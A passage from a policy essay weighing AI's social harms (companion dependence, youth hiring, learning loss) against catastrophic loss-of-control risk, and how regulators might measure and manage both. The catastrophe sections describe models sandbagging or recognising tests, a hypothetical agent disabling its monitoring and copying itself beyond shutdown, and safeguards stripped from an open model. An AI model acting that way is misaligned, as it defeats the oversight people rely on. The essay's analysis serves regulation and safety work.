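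About 23% of all participants wanted the AI more over time while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependency is forming. They estimate one additional person with this pattern for every 11 who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one. At that rate, a million such users would include about 91,000 more people with the pattern. The pattern is a warning sign rather than a diagnosis, and the estimate doesn't compare using a chatbot with not using one. Still, this evidence is close to what a regulator would need to say that a particular design induces dependence, and it would be hard to get from complaints or usage figures.

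The same trial casts doubt on how companion laws define the products they cover. Participants became most attached to moderately relationship-seeking models, and Kirk and colleagues found that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway to that level. Most participants who had used AI for company or emotional support had used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT.

Ordinary, practical use of AI may also contribute to social alienation. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Of these users, 84.4% used AI mainly for productivity. The longer break reduced loneliness slightly, and the difference remained two weeks after people went back to AI. They saw more people during the break, partly because they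 asked friends and colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from a chatbot. Some of the effect could come from taking part in the study, since people who know they are giving something up may make a special effort to be sociable. But if even half of the effect is real, rules that exempt work assistants will miss one way AI weakens social ties.

A larger gap is that the French and British trials studied adults and the UBC participants were university students, while the strictest rules in China and California protect children. The case for those rules rests on suicides, lawsuits and existing beliefs about adolescents. No ethics committee would readily approve a trial that gives lonely 13-year-olds a romantic AI companion. A trial like that of Zhao and colleagues, but with teenagers who already use companions and take a break with their parents' consent, would be much easier to defend.

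### Jobs

Economists can't give AI to some occupations and withhold it from others. Instead, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, several prominent studies look for a correlation between a measure of each occupation's exposure to AI and recent employment data.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) track employment using records from ADP, an American payroll company, for between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They find no widespread job losses. Employment in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The exception is workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment in AI-exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers.

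The 19% is the gap between the more and less exposed occupations, not the share of the more exposed jobs that disappeared. For every 100 young people in the more exposed occupations in November 2022, there were about 89 in June 2026. For every 100 in the less exposed occupations, there were about 110. The difference of 21 is 19% of 110, and nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

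Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, so they don't establish that AI caused the gap. Their best evidence that it did is that employment has declined in occupations where people use AI to replace human tasks, but is flat or rising where they use it mostly to assist with their work. The gap has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which weakens the argument that high rates caused it.

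Education is the most serious complication. Without any adjustment, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations did about 18 percentage points worse than in the least exposed fifth. When the economists compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference shrinks to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work brings it to 8 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Payroll data can't show which of two explanations is right. Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is good at the written, teachable knowledge that degrees provide, so adjusting for education may remove part of the effect the economists are trying to measure.

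The data have two further problems. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger at ADP's clients than in national surveys. The economists' 2026 summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, adds that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

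Young people are losing ground in the job market because firms are hiring fewer of them, while departures have not risen. This matters for policy whatever is causing the decline in hiring, because the Beijing arbitration ruling can't help people who aren't hired.

South Korea has the most dramatic figures. Asia Business Daily's *AI Accelerates Youth Unemployment* (2026) reports on an August study by the Bank of Korea, the central bank, which used pension records and a labour force survey. Over four years, people aged 15 to 29 lost 285,000 jobs, 94% of them in industries with high exposure to AI. People in their fifties gained 230,000, mostly in the same industries. Young people's share of new hires fell from 36.9% before the pandemic to 29.3% in 2024–2026. IANS's *AI-exposed sectors see sharp drop in youth employment* (2026) reports that youth employment in IT services fell by 31.4%. Unlike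 in the United States, the number of young workers who lost existing jobs in exposed industries also rose, from 37,000 in 2016–2019 to 49,000 in the past four years.

The Bank of Korea's researchers say that AI isn't the only cause. Oh Samil, who leads the team, mentions a return to normal after excessive hiring during the pandemic and employers' long-standing preference for experience. The Bank starts its count in 2022 because ChatGPT appeared late that year, but technology firms had just been on a hiring spree, so the count would show a large fall in IT even if AI had no effect. South Korea also has fewer young people every year, which would lower the total number of young workers but wouldn't by itself explain why nearly all the losses were in industries exposed to AI.

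The Banque de France found a milder version of the same pattern in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026). Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations, but there has been no discernible fall in the total number of employees. This fits the American finding about hiring, but the fall in permanent hiring could also mean that employers are offering more temporary contracts.

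Statistics Canada, by contrast, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, as it would in an ordinary slump. A national average could still hide an effect on a few occupations, but the Canadian result is a reason not to attribute all youth unemployment to AI.

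Together, the American, Korean and French studies are stronger evidence of an effect on entry-level hiring than any one of them alone, though weaker than three separate studies would normally be. All three countries had a pandemic and then a rise in interest rates, and either could have affected office and technology jobs in all three at the same time, producing similar results. The studies also measure jobs and hiring, so they provide little evidence about alienation in Marx's sense.

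### Learning and judgement

Researchers can attribute harm to AI much more easily in a classroom. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. During maths practice, some classes used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some used a tutor version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers, and some had only their books and notes. All the students then took an exam without AI.

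The ordinary chatbot improved students' practice results by 48% and the tutor version by 127%. In the exam, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor version did about as well as those without AI. The ordinary chatbot probably left students worse prepared because many of them asked it for the answers.

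This is cleaner evidence than anything available on employment, because the researchers controlled who had which tool and the exam measured the outcome directly. But the study covered only a few maths sessions, so we can't tell from it whether the students would have caught up by the end of the year, or whether years of AI use weaken a person's ability to weigh arguments, which is closer to what Xin and TC260 worry about. The tutor's result is at least as useful to a regulator as the 17%, since it suggests that much of the harm depends on how a company designs the tool, which a rule can change.

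### Catastrophe

AI has not yet caused a global catastrophe, so researchers can't compare victims with a control group or calculate how often such events happen. They can instead divide a possible catastrophe into steps and study each one separately. For example, a model would need the ability to escape human control, a tendency to try, and a way past the people and software monitoring it.

Most of the evidence on existential risk comes from tests of what models can do, such as break into a computer network or work for long periods without help. Developers and government institutes run these tests. The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, judged that models did not yet have the abilities that a serious loss of control would require, but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous work. It recorded disagreement among its expert contributors about how likely such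 an outcome was. It also cautioned that pre-release test results do not reliably predict what a model will do after release, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

Tests of this kind are better at establishing danger than at ruling it out. A model that breaks into a network during a test has that ability. A model that fails may still be able to do it, because the testers may have given it poor tools or instructions, or the model may have held back. A finding that a model is too weak to be dangerous may also be out of date within months, since it applies only to that model.

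In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

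Outsiders can't tell how much a clean result should reassure them unless they know how good the company's checks are. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that the checks never raise a false alarm. If the checks catch 95% of misaligned models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If they catch only 60%, it lowers the chance to about 4%. The company publishes the same result in both cases.

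METR also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This matters for regulators who rely on the summaries developers publish under SB 53.

Incidents such as those TC260 describes are the other main source of evidence, but counts of them are hard to interpret. If a company discloses twice as many incidents this year, its models may be behaving worse, or it may have more users or better monitoring. Reporting duties in California and New York will improve the counts, but calculating a rate also requires the number of tasks the agents carried out.

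AI incidents are harder to interpret than aviation near misses. Aviation authorities learn a lot from near misses because they have also investigated crashes and know what tends to lead to one. Nobody knows whether an AI agent's working around a blocked website is an early sign of catastrophe or mere persistence. Deciding which it is takes judgment, and experts asked for probabilities give very different ones.

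### Counting harms and finding their causes

Regulators can count cases of social harm but often can't establish the cause, and they have no past cases of catastrophe to count. The table shows what this means for each harm.

| | What regulators can count | Best method so far | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence and loneliness | Users who report either | Trials that assign or withdraw AI | Trials last weeks and mostly leave out children |
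| Job loss | Jobs and hires by age and occupation | Comparison of more and less exposed occupations | Other shocks hit the same occupations |
| Weaker learning | Exam results without AI | Trials in classrooms | Short trials, few subjects |
| Loss of control | Incidents, but no catastrophes | Capability tests and outside review | Unknown link between test results and catastrophe |

Even a good trial can miss part of a social harm. If a teenager's friends all spend their evenings with chatbots, she has fewer people to see, whether or not she uses one herself. In a trial that compares her with those friends, her loneliness would be part of the baseline. To detect this effect, researchers would have to compare whole schools or towns, ideally ones where a service arrives at different times.

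Governments could also collect more useful data. China's companion Measures require companies to report hours of use, but regulators can't separate cause from effect with that data, as the trial by Fang and colleagues showed. They would learn more if companies switched off one feature, such as memory, for a randomly chosen group of consenting adults and then asked both groups about their lives. Companies often run experiments like this to see what keeps users on an app.

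No such experiment is available for catastrophe, and the fact that no catastrophe has happened yet is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is the same every year. Four years have passed since ChatGPT's release without one, which is compatible with an annual chance as high as 53% at the usual 95% confidence level. Almost nobody believes the chance is near that high, but they have other reasons, because this record can't rule it out. Lowering that upper limit to 5% would take 58 years without a catastrophe, with the models unchanged throughout. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) likewise describes effects on work and education as building up gradually, but the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe as not well enough understood.

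## Arguments for managing both together

Several scholars argue for handling social harm and catastrophe together, even though the evidence on them differs enough that it might suggest separate rules. They say that both have the same causes, that one can grow into the other, that the same regulatory tools work on both, and that a joint campaign is more likely to produce laws.

### Shared causes

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argue in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that immediate problems, such as privacy and biased algorithms, are connected to the risks of AI with broad superhuman abilities. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt describes a market failure that could link the two kinds of harm. AI companies are under pressure to outpace competitors and are unlikely to pay for the harm their products do to society. By Kolt's count, only about 2%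 of papers at the leading AI conference dealt with safety.

The argument from shared causes has three premises. Competition and weak accountability lead companies to take too little care. This contributes to both social damage and catastrophic risk. Governments can correct it with measures that apply to AI in general. The first two premises are plausible. A company that releases an AI companion without checking whether users become dependent is responding to much the same pressure as one that releases an AI agent without checking whether it obeys a shutdown command.

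*Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by Arbel, Tokson and Lin, defends the third premise. They use "systemic regulation" to mean regulating AI as a technology, from design and training through testing to release, as well as its particular uses. Regulators would have to approve a system in advance. An IBM representative told Congress to regulate only applications, such as screening job applicants, and Arbel and colleagues call this myopic. They argue that many risks exist wherever AI operates, that a separate law for each risk would leave gaps, and that people will use general-purpose systems in ways the developers never intended. A broad review might also catch harms nobody has foreseen.

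But a shared cause doesn't imply a shared remedy. Cars cause both crashes and smog, but seat belts don't reduce smog. Making AI companies liable for damage has the same problem, because liability falls short for a different reason in each case. If a developer worth $10 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $100 million because it can't lose more than it owns. If a companion app does $200 worth of harm to each of 4 million users, the total harm is $800 million, but if only one user in a thousand can prove it, the company pays $800,000.

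Both companies pay for only a tiny fraction of the harm, the developer because it is too small to pay more and the app company because its victims can't prove their losses. No fine will fix the developer's incentives, so the government has to act before any harm occurs, for example by requiring approval. For the app company, a penalty for each affected user, along the lines of Adam's Law, might be enough.

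Concentrated power is often named as another shared cause of social alienation and existential risk. A few companies decide how the AI that millions of people use will behave, and they have the money to influence legislators. Breaking them up would reduce that power, but it could also intensify the race between them and would make supervision harder, because regulators would have more developers to oversee.

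Arbel and colleagues could reply that one authority can test both a car's brakes and its exhaust before anyone drives it. They accept narrow laws on particular harms, don't claim that a single rule would be enough, and see no reason why addressing one category should hinder addressing another. This is a good defence of a shared approval process with separate tests. Such a process still suits loss of control better than the social harms, because dependence develops over months of use and an inspector can't tell from examining a model whether it will cause unemployment.

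Their approach to uncertainty also gives priority to catastrophic risks. They recommend a "maximin" strategy, choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. If extinction is a possible outcome, loneliness and unemployment will never be the worst case. Maximin can therefore justify strict oversight of very advanced systems, but it gives a regulator almost no help in deciding how strict to be with companion apps.

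### How social damage could lead to catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes the bolder claim that social harms can themselves add up to an existential risk. She contrasts a "decisive" route, in which a superintelligent system abruptly causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline, with an "accumulative" route, in which many smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover until some event triggers a collapse that can't be undone. Greenhouse gases work similarly, since each emission seems minor but the total can change the climate irreversibly.

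Kasirzadeh explains the accumulative route with systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect each other. A local disturbance spreads through the links between the economy, politics and the military, and it can grow as it spreads, for example when one AI system builds on another's mistake. Each shock leaves less capacity to absorb the next one, and beyond some threshold even a small shock can bring down the whole system.

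Her illustration is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets collapse and people riot. Distrust makes it harder to restore order, governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

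This scenario depends on a cyberattack that blacks out three continents. That would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society, and laws such as SB 53 already target such attacks. AI companions are part of the background in 2040, but loneliness plays no role in the collapse. The scenario is a stronger argument for acting on manipulation, surveillance and insecure devices than on emotional dependence.

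Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, which is what would make the collapse existential. Another objection is that nobody can predict how so many small harms will interact. She replies that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. That may be right, but she leaves the critical thresholds to later research, and without them a regulator can't tell how close society is to collapse.

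#### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route that doesn't require a collapse. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Voters and consumers exert some control deliberately, but people also have influence because governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. This second form of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If AI can do what people do, both forms weaken, even if every AI system follows its instructions.

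The argument can be set out in six steps, and the evidence for them gets thinner towards the end.

1. AI replaces human work. Companies adopt it because their competitors do, and because copying a trained model is cheaper than training another person. *Evidence: partial.* Hiring of young people has weakened in some exposed occupations, but the studies don't show replacement across whole economies.
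2. AI replaces human company and creativity. It can offer a patience and affection that many people struggle to find elsewhere. *Evidence: partial and short-term.* In trials lasting a few weeks, AI use reduced some kinds of contact with other people, but there is no conclusive evidence of long-term substitution.
3. People lose economic influence. Labour has long received about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending is about 70%. People without wages buy less, so companies have less reason to produce what they need. *Evidence: good for the link between wages and spending.* Whether people lose influence also depends on how much governments redistribute.
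4. States stop depending on their citizens. They tax AI profits instead of wages, and machines replace police officers, soldiers and officials. *Evidence: by analogy.* States that live on oil revenue often answer less to their citizens.
5. Institutions stop serving people. Elections may continue, but AI drafts and interprets laws that few people understand, and the state can stop protests before they grow. *Evidence: mostly speculative*, although governments already use AI for surveillance.
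6. People can't reverse the change. They may stay comfortable without any say over the future, or AI systems may outbid them for land and energy until they can't meet basic needs. *Evidence: none.*

The oil comparison in step four is useful but incomplete. Norway became rich from oil and remained democratic, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found oil. If AI revenue works like oil revenue, the condition of a country's institutions when the money arrives may matter more than the amount.

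Good economic news early on would not refute the argument. In a simplified simulation by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so a government that waited for wages to fall might act too late. However, the simulation assumes that AI will eventually take over every task, so it isn't evidence that this will happen.

Small disagreements about each step lead to large disagreements about the outcome. If the first step happens and each of the other five has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of reaching the end is 59%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 3%, which would still be alarming for a permanent outcome. These numbers are invented, but they help explain how two people can accept the same evidence on jobs and disagree greatly about humanity's future.

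#### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that both papers treat people as onlookers. Disruptive technology has repeatedly led to organised resistance, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the American screenwriters who demanded protection from AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may organise better than earlier workers did. Jedlička also expects the effects to differ between countries. The European Union, with its tradition of workers' rights and social security, may absorb job losses better than others, so disempowerment might not be global.

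The Wuhan taxi drivers' protest supports this objection, since it seems to have changed how Chinese officials thought about AI and jobs. But Jedlička overstates the objection by claiming that the two papers include only feedback that makes matters worse. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative route allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation and protest, and explain why both might fail. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend those profits on influencing laws and public opinion, and AI surveillance could make protest much harder.

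Timing probably matters most, because a strike threatens an employer only while the employer needs the strikers. Resistance would therefore have to succeed during the first few steps. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of early machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that conflict over AI could turn violent. The objection is a reason to think a smooth loss of power is less likely, but not to think the alternatives are safe.

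#### Remedies that make the other harm worse

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments have a practical reason to consider both harms together, because a remedy for one can worsen the other. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. This would relieve much of the hardship of losing a job, so a ministry that measured only poverty would judge the policy a success. But citizens would then depend on the state for their income, and the state would no longer need their taxes.

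Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue, partly to subsidise human participation in important sectors, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and measuring AI's share of the economy separately from that of labour and capital. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping humans' gradual loss of influence to AI. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because a country that adopts them on its own may fall behind others that don't.

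Job loss fits this argument much more clearly than companion dependence does. A worker without wages loses bargaining power immediately, whereas a lonely person with a chatbot still works, votes and pays taxes. Companions would matter politically if their makers used them to shape what people believe, or if the systems did so themselves. The argument therefore gives governments more reason to link loss of control to employment policy than to companion rules. Yet in both China and California, the most detailed rules on social harm cover companions.

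### Testing the shared tools

Even if the two harms were unrelated, governments might save effort by using the same tools for both. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) offers a way to look for overlaps. It describes risks by seven features, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether the harm comes from an AI's competence or its failure, and whether it spreads to people who weren't involved. It also lists safeguards suited to each feature.

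Chin applies this method to catastrophic risks, but it also works for AI companions. Dependence on a companion and loss of control can both result from an AI being very good at something, such as holding a user's attention or getting around restrictions. Chin's safeguard against harmful competence is to test what a model can do. The two harms differ in other features, such as how far they spread beyond the user.

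Two hypothetical cases show how much the tools can share. In the companion case, an app with 2 million users changes its characters so that they plead with anyone who tries to leave. Over the next year, thousands of users stop seeing their friends. In the agent case, an AI that maintains a company's servers turns off its monitoring and copies itself to outside computers, where the company can't shut it down.

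#### Incident reporting

Mandatory reporting is better suited to the case of an AI agent that turns off its monitoring, because this happens at a particular moment and a law can set a deadline for reporting it. Reporting fails if the agent hides its actions well, because a company can't report something it hasn't noticed.

The harm from a companion app may not be noticeable on any given day. A database of incidents would record emergencies such as suicide attempts, but miss the gradual withdrawal from friends that worries regulators. Regulators could instead require a report whenever the share of users who spend more than four hours a day on the app doubles. That would help, but it is a form of monitoring rather than incident reporting.

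#### Audits

An auditor could say goodbye to the companion 1,000 times and count how often it pleads. If it pleads in one conversation out of 200, the auditor should expect about five cases and has less than a 1% chance of seeing none. Rarer behaviour is much harder to find. If the agent tries to evade control in one task out of a million, a test with 1,000 tasks has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing, yet a company that runs a million tasks a day should expect about one attempt daily.

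The agent might also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Its auditor therefore has to check the agent's environment as well as its behaviour, including which systems it can reach and whether the shutdown switch works without the agent's cooperation.

The companion audit has a different weakness because it measures the character's behaviour and not its effect on users. The company could remove the pleading and have the character fall into a hurt silence instead. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, warns that companies learn to satisfy regulatory categories while the harm continues. The paper offers no data of its own, but the warning applies to any audit with a predictable checklist.

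#### Developer duties

Duties such as testing before release work when the developer controls whatever causes the harm. In the agent case, the developer trained the model and may decide what it can access by default. In the companion case, the app company may have rented a general-purpose model and written the clingy personality itself, perhaps without the developer's knowledge. A duty on the developer would not cover the app company, which made the harmful choice, so the law would need a separate duty for it.

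Both duties become much weaker once anyone can download a model. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment in which MIT researchers spent about $200 to remove the safeguards from a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train. The altered model gave advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. Removing a companion chatbot's limits on flattery or romance is presumably no harder.

#### Monitoring after release

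Monitoring is the best of the four tools for companion apps because the company can track its users for months and withdraw a feature that harms them. But the most informative data are also the most private, since people tell these apps things they wouldn't tell a doctor.

In the agent case, a trend that emerges over several months is useless if the copies are already on other computers, so the company needs a system that detects the copying attempt and cuts off access at once. Unlike a companion that only talks, an agent may also be able to disable its monitoring, as this one did, so the monitoring has to run somewhere the agent can't reach.

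These results support a shared agency more than shared tests. One agency could keep a register of AI systems, receive reports and have the legal power to inspect companies. It would still need psychologists to assess AI companions and security engineers to assess AI agents. Kasirzadeh proposes a similar arrangement on a larger scale, in which separate bodies would monitor different sectors and share data on accumulating harms, while a central authority would oversee advanced AI development with controls similar to those on nuclear weapons.

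Sharing too many regulatory checks could be dangerous. Kolt recommends a portfolio of diverse, uncorrelated regulatory strategies, so that the failure of one doesn't cause the others to fail. If two independent checks each miss 20% of dangerous systems, only 4% would get past both. If an agency merges the checks to save money, that figure could rise to 20%.

### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

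Legislators can vote for the same law without settling any of these questions. In *Bridging the gap*, Stix and Maas propose that people who worry about near-term harms and those who worry about long-term ones seek an "incompletely theorized agreement". The term comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who used it for cases in which people agree on a decision but not on the theory behind it, as when judges support the same ruling for different reasons.

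A parents' organisation might support independent audits because it wants safer AI companions, while a group worried about extinction might support them because it distrusts what developers report about their models. The argument depends on there being enough such measures, on cooperation making them more likely to pass, and on each side being able to keep its own reasons. California's plans for independent auditors suggest that the first condition is realistic.

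Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, wanted to reconcile "presentists" and "futurists" through their common interest in AI, and to redraw the factions according to why people want to develop it. Stix and Maas's proposal is less ambitious and easier to try, because people can support an audit law without joining a new faction.

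Arbel and colleagues add that fear of catastrophe can bring attention and money to AI regulation and win over people who would not normally care about privacy or discrimination. They compare this to climate change, where people who recognise present damage are also likely to recognise long-term risks. The comparison is a little too favourable. Cutting emissions reduces both present and future climate damage, so people worried about either want the same policy, but limiting a companion app's hours does nothing to stop an AI agent from escaping.

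An agreement like this can also hide a conflict until somebody has to divide the money. For example, both groups might help create an audit office with a budget of $20 million. A year-long study of teenagers who use AI companions would cost $8 million and a secure laboratory for testing agents would cost $15 million, so the office couldn't afford both. The legislators would have left their reasons out of the law to get it passed, so the director would have no basis in the law for choosing. A director trained in psychology might well choose differently from one trained in computer security, and the appointment could decide the matter without public debate.

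The two framings can also conflict over whether companies should publish their models, not only over budgets. People who fear concentrated power may want models published so that anyone can use them, while people who fear catastrophe may want to prevent this because nobody can recall a published model. Arbel and colleagues suggest that some laws may deter the development of open-source AI, which could split a coalition that agreed on audits.

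Supporters can reply that arguing over an existing office's budget is better than having no office. The two sides may never agree on a common theory, but they can settle some of the conflict in advance, for example by reserving a minimum share of the budget for each kind of harm. This reply works well for measures that produce information, such as audits and research, because each side can use the results for its own purposes. It is much less convincing for bans, because a developer either publishes a model or doesn't, and the two sides can't divide that decision between them.

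### The danger of a very broad category

A government that groups loneliness, unemployment and runaway AI together has a reason to interfere almost anywhere, because nearly anything a chatbot says could affect someone's relationships, work or judgement. For example, a chatbot that advises a woman to leave a violent husband undermines a real-world relationship, which China's companion Measures tell providers not to do. A sensible official would see no problem, but one instructed to reduce divorce might. The Measures also prohibit subversive content, so rules that protect dependent users already restrict political speech.

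Adding existential risk to the category makes this worse, because voters may accept extraordinary powers to prevent human extinction, and an official could then use those powers on the mildest harms in that category. Monitoring every large training run is a plausible response to a threat to humanity, but reading teenagers' conversations with their chatbots is not, even if the same chapter of a government framework covers both.

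Some of the best support for this objection comes from people who want governments to take slow harms seriously. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state with the power to protect people from harmful AI-driven culture could become the main judge of acceptable expression, which would weaken its accountability to voters. Kasirzadeh describes a cycle in which governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments increase it further. An intrusive system for monitoring social harm could start that cycle and add to the risk it was meant to reduce.

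Broad categories can also make it harder to say who is responsible. If a 15-year-old becomes dependent on an AI companion, the model's developer can blame the app company, which can blame the parents, who can blame the school. Arbel and colleagues note that AI harms are often hard to trace to one wrongdoer. Calling the harm "systemic" lets everyone involved avoid blame, including government departments. A framework that covers employment, mental health and cybersecurity may belong to so many ministries that none has to answer for the results.

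Paz argues that regulation often moves harm to places where monitoring is weaker and responsibility more diffuse. This may have happened on a small scale in China, where other chatbot services reported an influx of users after Doubao and Qwen removed their custom agents. It is unclear whether those users ended up safer, and a regulator that counted only the deleted agents would not be able to tell.

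The most practical approach is to use the broad category for research and much narrower ones for orders and penalties. A statistics office can survey people anonymously about AI use, work and loneliness without any power over what a chatbot says. A law can name the company, the prohibited act and the person it protects, for instance by forbidding an app company to let a character threaten self-harm when a child logs off. This separation is hardest to maintain when one agency does both jobs. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) collects companion apps' security assessments and enforces the rules for those apps, and it is also the country's main internet censor.

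## Whether concern about extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics think talk of human extinction uses up attention, money and legislators' time needed to help people already harmed by AI. This claim is causal, so critics must show that present harms get less than they would have if nobody had raised extinction, not only that extinction gets a lot of attention.

The share of spending that goes to present harms can be a misleading measure of crowding out. Suppose foundations spend $100 million a year on the risks of AI, $60 million of it on present harms, and a few years later spend $300 million a year, $90 million of it on present harms. The share for present harms has halved, from 60% to 30%, but the groups working on them have 50% more money. Concern about extinction has crowded out their work only if they would have had more than $90 million without that concern.

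The claim that concern about extinction crowds out attention to present harms can be about public concern, research funding or legislation. Public concern has no fixed total, because people can worry more about everything at once. Research budgets are fixed in the short run, but fear of extinction may attract donors who would never have paid for work on biased algorithms. Legislative time is the scarcest of the three, since a session ends on a set date and a committee can't spend the same hour on two bills. Evidence that settles the claim about public concern may therefore be of very little use in judging the claim about legislation.

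### The critics' case

The rights group AlgorithmWatch makes all three versions of the claim. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) doesn't dismiss long-term risks, and it accepts that work on present accountability and long-term safety could in theory inform each other. It blames longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions, for a conflict in which "one framework is designed to override the other". On that view, a 1% chance of extinction multiplied by a nearly infinite number of future people outweighs any present harm, including violations of rights that many people think should never be traded away.

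The Brussels think tank CEPS had attacked the same philosophy a year and a half earlier. Its paper *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024) starts from the normal government practice of comparing a policy with doing nothing and discounting later effects. CEPS argues that longtermists set the discount rate at zero and end up with survival as their only goal, which they can't weigh against education, jobs or AI's possible help with pandemics and climate change. CEPS objects mostly to these lost benefits. It mentions distraction from present harms only in an aside and defers discussing it.

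Both critiques are better arguments against longtermism than against worrying about extinction. At a discount rate of 3% a year, €1 trillion of damage 200 years from now counts as only €2.7 billion today, but the same damage in 20 years counts as about €554 billion. Discounting makes a catastrophe negligible only if it is far away, and many people who fear one from AI expect it within decades. They don't need to count future generations either, because a 1% chance of killing everyone now alive means more than 80 million expected deaths. Loi and colleagues' other objection is harder to answer, because the 1% is a personal judgement about something that has never happened and can't be checked against past cases.

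Domino and Weedon (2026) wrote *Who Is AI Risk For?* in September, after warnings from the heads of leading AI companies had dominated mainstream discussion for two weeks. They argue that when people treat risk as a technical property of models, technical fixes take precedence over rights, accountability and remedies for those harmed. This subtler form of crowding out could happen even with plenty of money and time. For example, someone whom a hiring algorithm wrongly rejects needs a way to appeal, but an expert in testing models for dangerous abilities may never think of that.

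Loi and colleagues also suspect that companies like to discuss extinction because doing so has no near-term financial consequences for them. That was easier to believe in 2025 than after June 2026, when, as Domino and Weedon recount, a US export control directive led Anthropic to suspend access to its newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

A related argument is that talk of extinction creates hype, which brings in investment and draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates these steps and finds each one doubtful. ChatGPT probably increased both the investment and the fear, so the fear need not have caused the investment. The paper finds it more plausible that technology executives distract from present harms by opposing regulation and promoting self-regulation, but they could do that without mentioning extinction.

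### Public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from three survey experiments with 10,800 people, which Hoes and Gilardi ran between February and June 2024 and reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British. One group read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as an existential risk. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups.

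Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings, in points. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for testing 69 hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
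|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

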